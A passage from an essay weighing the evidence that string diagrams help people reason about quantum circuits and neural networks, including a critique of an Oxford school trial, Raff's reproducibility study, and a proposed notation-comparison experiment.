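Computers are well suited to diagram rewriting, since each step consists of finding a pattern in a graph and replacing it. For example, Piedeleu and Zanasi report that the ZX-calculus, a diagram language for quantum circuits, is the basis of state-of-the-art programs for simplifying such circuits. Proof assistants can check this kind of reasoning. Users of the proof assistant homotopy.io build a proof by manipulating the diagram, and the VyZX project verifies rules of the ZX-calculus in the proof assistant Coq.

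Recent work on neural networks in Lean takes a different approach. Yang and Shan's rules for einsum operate on text, and Ladner and Althoff's proof covers steps in a numerical verifier. Abbott and Zardini's software can turn an architecture into a hypergraph, but they have not yet added the rewrite rules. None of these projects uses categorical semantics to certify a circuit in a trained model.

Such a certificate would also have to account for rounding. Rewrite rules assume exact arithmetic, but computers round after each operation. In the standard 64-bit format, adding 1 to $10^{16}$ and then subtracting $10^{16}$ gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. A rule that reorders additions can therefore change what a program returns, even though it is sound for real numbers. A proof about a network as it runs on a computer needs error bounds even when the equation is exact.

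### Equations as training goals

One could also train a network to satisfy equations instead of proving them about a finished network. *A Pattern Language for Machine Learning Tasks* (Fan, Laakkonen et al., 2024) defines a *task* as an equation between two diagrams that contain trainable boxes. For example, the task of an autoencoder is $\mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(x)) = x$, where the encoder compresses data and the decoder reconstructs it. To train the autoencoder, one chooses a measure of the difference between the two sides and minimizes its average over the data.

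*Neural Alchemy*, a post from the CyberCat Institute (2025), promotes this approach with an example about editing photographs. One network, *get*, reads whether a person is smiling. Another, *put*, takes a photograph and a new value and returns an edited photograph. Besides training *get* on labelled faces, the designers want three equations to hold:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{get}(\mathrm{put}(s, v)) &= v, \\
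\mathrm{put}(s, \mathrm{get}(s)) &= s, \\
\mathrm{put}(\mathrm{put}(s, v), \mathrm{get}(s)) &= s .
\end{aligned}$$

Under the equations, reading after writing returns the new value, writing the existing value changes nothing, and writing the old value back undoes an edit. Fan and colleagues trained networks on tasks of this kind and could change a person's smile, the colour of a shape, or the value of a handwritten digit while leaving the rest of the image mostly unchanged. The equations helped them design a useful training objective.

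However, a low training loss does not prove that an equation holds. If the average squared error over 10,000 photographs is 0.0001, every photograph might have an error of 0.01, or one might have an error of 1 and the others none. The average also doesn't measure the error on photographs outside the data. Fan and colleagues can prove that one set of equations implies another, but such a proof applies to a trained network only if the first set holds exactly after training. If the equations hold only approximately, errors can build up over the derivation.

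Training can succeed even when its equations cannot all be satisfied. In a *generative adversarial network*, a generator makes fake images and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. One equation requires the discriminator to recognize every fake, and another requires the generator to fool it every time. The post acknowledges that no pair of functions satisfies both, yet such networks learn to produce convincing images.

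The post also suggests that interpretability researchers specify the behaviour they want instead of examining a network's internals. That could make some investigations unnecessary, but it doesn't establish what the internals do, which is what a circuit claim describes. The autoencoder's equation holds for any encoding that the decoder can reverse, so it doesn't determine what the numbers in the encoding represent. Designers can constrain the representation further through the wiring. In one version of the photograph editor, *put* can only add a learned vector to the compressed image, so the network must add a smile by moving in a single direction. Someone still has to test whether moving in that direction changes only the smile, because that depends on the learned weights.

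## Whether people reason better with diagrams

No theorem can settle whether formal diagrams are clearer than equations, because clarity depends on the reader. The obvious test is to give people the same problems in both notations and compare how well they solve them. The best-known trial of string diagrams with learners, a quantum theory course for British school pupils, used only one notation, so it could not make this comparison.

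### Teaching quantum theory with pictures

The physicist Bob Coecke has argued since the 2000s that pictures could make quantum theory accessible to beginners. *Kindergarden quantum mechanics graduates* (2021) describes an early proposal that pupils using pictures could outperform their teachers using linear algebra. It also announces an experiment that would give the same tasks to pupils, Oxford postgraduates and other groups, such as art students. In *Quantum Picturalism* (2023), Dündar-Coecke, Yeh and colleagues published a plan for a narrower study. They wanted to find out whether diagrams are the most effective way to present quantum information theory, but their plan included only one course, with an exam at the end.

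The course taught the ZX-calculus, whose diagrams consist of green and red dots, called spiders, joined by wires. Connected spiders of the same colour merge. If a green and a red spider share two wires, both wires disappear. These rules are enough to prove that two CNOT gates in a row cancel out. (A CNOT gate flips the second qubit if the first is 1.) Here ● is green and ○ is red:

```
 ──●──●──         ──●──         ───────
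   │  │      =      ║      =
 ──○──○──         ──○──         ───────
```

The first step merges the spiders, and the second removes the two wires between them, leaving spiders that act as bare wires. In linear algebra, the same proof requires squaring a 4 × 4 matrix. Four qubits would require 16 × 16 matrices, but only two more wires in the diagram.

Dündar-Coecke, Puca and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Making the quantum world accessible to young learners through Quantum Picturalism*. They received 734 applications, removed applicants who were ineligible or could not commit the time, and picked 75 at random, subject to conditions such as gender balance. After withdrawals and replacements, 62 pupils aged 16 to 18 took part in the first weeks, and 54 finished. About four in five had known little or nothing about the subject. The training took 16 hours over eight weeks, including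 a weekly online tutorial. Random selection made the group more representative of the volunteers, but pupils who volunteer for a quantum theory course are not typical of pupils in general.

Nearly all the exam questions came from Oxford postgraduate exams, with small changes in wording. Pupils worked at home and had three weeks and a table of the rules. Of the 54 scripts, 36 (67%) reached the pass mark of 50%, and 20 (37%) earned a distinction, which required 70%.

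The published headline figures, 82% and 48%, exclude pupils who failed a two-part "canary" question, which checked whether they had engaged with the material at all. But the paper also states that nobody who failed this question could pass the exam, so these pupils should count as failures. Two developers of the formalism marked every script, and Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that employed several of the researchers, paid for the trial.

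The pupils clearly learned a good deal, since their average score was 58% and someone guessing at written questions would score close to zero. But the trial had no control group taught with linear algebra, so it can't show that diagrams work better. Comparing the pupils with Oxford postgraduates wouldn't help, because the postgraduate teaching that the exam is based on also uses the diagrams.

Dündar-Coecke and colleagues also suggest that pupils can learn this way without traditional mathematical skills, because exam scores did not correlate significantly with school mathematics grades. However, they had grades for only 37 pupils, and the measured correlation of 0.27 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to above 0.5.

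In *Can a 16-year-old really understand quantum teleportation?*, Borsten and Pise describe a five-day course that about 45 pupils attended at the University of Hertfordshire in 2026. After the course, the organizers were convinced that the diagrammatic method works, but the pupils had not yet taken the exam. Borsten and Pise report that studies with comparison groups are under way.

### What carries over to neural networks

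The trial is good evidence that beginners can learn to use a diagram language correctly in a few weeks. Researchers who study neural networks could presumably do the same, but they would probably benefit less. The main benefit for the pupils was not having to learn linear algebra first, and these researchers already know it.

Pictures may hinder experts. *Visualizing quantum states* (Bley, Rexigel and colleagues, 2025) discusses the *expertise reversal effect*, in which a visual aid that helps novices burdens experts with redundant information. The paper's pilot study is closer to a fair test than the school trial. Students solved some problems with standard symbols alone and others with added circles that show the numbers in a quantum state. Only 17 to 27 people took part in each survey, and the results depended on the student and the type of problem. *Visualization enhances Problem Solving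 in multi-Qubit Systems* (2025) reports that this kind of visual notation helps. But circles that display numbers are very different from string diagrams, which show how operations connect.

The rules of the ZX-calculus are also complete for qubits, so pupils can derive any true equation between qubit circuits by redrawing, an advantage that diagrams of transformers lack. The course left out some harder material, including the Schrödinger equation and the calculation of probabilities, but a course on transformers could not leave out softmax so easily. *Making Quantum Accessible* (2025), a review of teaching methods, considers the restriction to quantum computing and circuits the main disadvantage of the approach.

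Habits that are correct in one diagram language can also cause mistakes in another. The pupils learned that they could slide boxes freely along wires because only the connections matter. In Abbott and Zardini's diagrams of neural networks, some of these slides are invalid because the operations are nonlinear.

Most of the exam tested whether pupils could transform diagrams by exact rules. When asked which topics they had understood best, 50 of the 54 chose the introduction to spiders, but only 9 chose the week on causality. One pupil said that the third exam question, which many found the hardest, was conceptual and not about manipulating diagrams. Moving the shapes correctly seems to have been easier than understanding what they represent, which someone checking a circuit claim needs to do.

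### How researchers draw and read network figures

In *How Researchers Use Diagrams in Communicating Neural Network Systems*, Marshall, Freitas and Jay (2020) studied the informal figures that formal diagrams are meant to replace. They interviewed twelve experts on AI systems, gave them a card-sorting task, and collected their comments on realistic examples. The experts differed widely in how they drew, used and interpreted diagrams.

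*Why scholars are diagramming neural network models* (Marshall, Jay and Freitas, 2021) reports that all twelve experts used diagrams to learn how a system works. They reported confusion about what order to read a figure in, the purpose of the system, and missing details. Some wanted more information in a figure and others wanted less. The team's surveys of published figures also found great variety, perhaps because authors want to emphasize different things, such as the operations, the shape of the data, a worked example or the paper's new idea. Most figures depended heavily on English labels, which suggests that the shapes conveyed little.

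Formal diagrams would address some of these complaints, because they have a fixed reading direction and must show every axis. They would not explain what a system is for, and they might annoy readers who want less detail. They also would not remove all the variety, since Abbott does not expect two teams to draw the same architecture the same way.

In *Diagrammatic Summaries for Neural Architectures*, Marshall, Jay and Freitas (2021) propose guidelines for drawing diagrams and a formal standard that the research community would develop. The interviews support trying this, but Marshall and colleagues say they have not shown that the variety in diagrams is a problem. Even if it is, a standard would need to be tested separately on readers.

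### Equations and reproducibility

Abbott cites *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) as further evidence that current notation is inadequate. Edward Raff tried to implement the methods in 255 papers published from 1984 to 2017 without looking at the original code. A paper usually counted as reproduced if the new program confirmed at least 75% of its claims. Raff reproduced 162 papers, or 63.5%, and had less success with papers that had more equations per page.

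This correlation does not show that diagrams would help. Suppose theoretical papers have six equations per page and Raff can reproduce 40% of these papers, while empirical papers have two per page and Raff can reproduce 80%. Raff would then reproduce equation-heavy papers less often, even if redrawing every equation as a diagram made no difference. The real correlation could arise this way, since Raff reproduced 31 of 84 mainly theoretical papers and 66 of 80 mainly empirical ones.

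Raff tested one alternative explanation, that papers with more equations describe more difficult algorithms, and found no significant relationship. But papers with more equations tended to be less readable, which Raff measured by the number of readings needed to write the program. Papers that needed only one reading had 2.25 equations per page, compared with 3.6 to 3.9 for the rest. Equations may well make a paper harder to read, but authors could replace some of them with prose or detailed pseudocode just as well as with diagrams. Raff reproduced 14 of the 17 papers with pseudocode nearly as detailed as a program, but only 23 of the 57 with a terse list of steps.

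Raff also measured more directly whether pictures help, by counting the figures in each paper that explained the method. Raff expected these figures to make reproduction easier, but their number had no significant relationship with reproduction or readability. The figures were informal, so this isn't evidence against formal diagrams, but it is at least as relevant as the result about equations.

Deep learning papers were also among the easiest to reproduce. Raff succeeded with 27 of 28, compared with 135 of the other 227 (59%). The overall success rate of 63.5% mostly reflects other kinds of machine learning, so it is weak evidence that researchers describe neural networks poorly. Raff made every attempt alone and reports relying on programming to make up for weaker mathematics, so equations may be less of an obstacle for other readers.

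### Adoption and learning cost

String diagrams have become popular in quantum computing. *String Diagrams for Quantum Foundations, Computing and Natural Language Processing* (2026) cites a website that lists more than 300 papers related to the ZX-calculus. *High schoolers excel at Oxford quantum course using pictorial mathematics* (Coecke, Kissinger and colleagues, 2025) reports that ten quantum computing companies have published work with these methods. The notation probably helps specialists, since they keep using it, but some of the benefit comes from programs that use its rules to simplify circuits. The number of papers is therefore a poor measure of how well people read the diagrams.

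Marshall and colleagues' surveys cover neural network figures in general, so they do not provide a comparable number for interpretability. Getting one would require counting how many papers about circuits use diagrams with formal rules.

Abbott argues that neural circuit diagrams "only need to be learned once", whereas every paper now has its own scheme. This is a good argument if researchers agree on one diagram language, but they already have several to choose from. For example, two adjacent wires with nothing between them represent one array in Abbott's diagrams but two separate values in an ordinary Cartesian diagram. Until researchers settle on one convention, readers will have to learn several and remember which one a paper uses.

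### An experiment that could settle the question

Abbott offers worked diagrams and a notebook of matching code as evidence of clarity, while Taylor offers a personal impression of tensor diagrams. Neither compares how well readers do with different notations. An experiment could do this by asking people to find planted errors in each notation.

Participants in an experiment comparing diagrams with named-axis equations should know linear algebra but neither notation, and should spend equal time learning each. They would then read descriptions of small transformer circuits, about half of which contain an error. One group would get the first set of circuits as diagrams and the second as equations, and the other group would get the reverse. Both versions have to contain the same information, or the experiment would only show that complete descriptions are better than incomplete ones. A third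 version could use code.

The type of error matters as much as the notation:

| Planted error | What a reader needs to find it |
|---|---|
| Softmax runs along the wrong axis | A clear view of the axes |
| The key matrix appears in place of the value matrix | A clear view of the types |
| A proof splits the softmax of a sum into a sum of softmaxes | Knowledge of which steps are valid |
| A head is supposed to copy tokens, but its weights suppress them | A calculation with the weights |

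Diagrams seem most likely to help with the first two errors, but software can find the key-matrix error automatically if the axes have names. For the third, a drawing may make the invalid step easier to see, or it may make the step look natural, as seems to have happened in Englberger and Dhami's mistaken proof about stacking boxes. The last error matters most for circuit claims, and the wiring does not help people find it.

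The researchers would record how many errors participants find, how often they object to a correct description, and how long they take. If participants answer by pointing to a numbered step, nobody has to judge their answers' quality. Detecting an improvement from 60% to 75% would take about 150 answers per notation. Thirty people could supply these by judging five faulty descriptions in each notation, although more people would be safer because answers from the same person are not independent. Repeating the test a few months later would show whether people still remember the rules, which the school trial did not measure.
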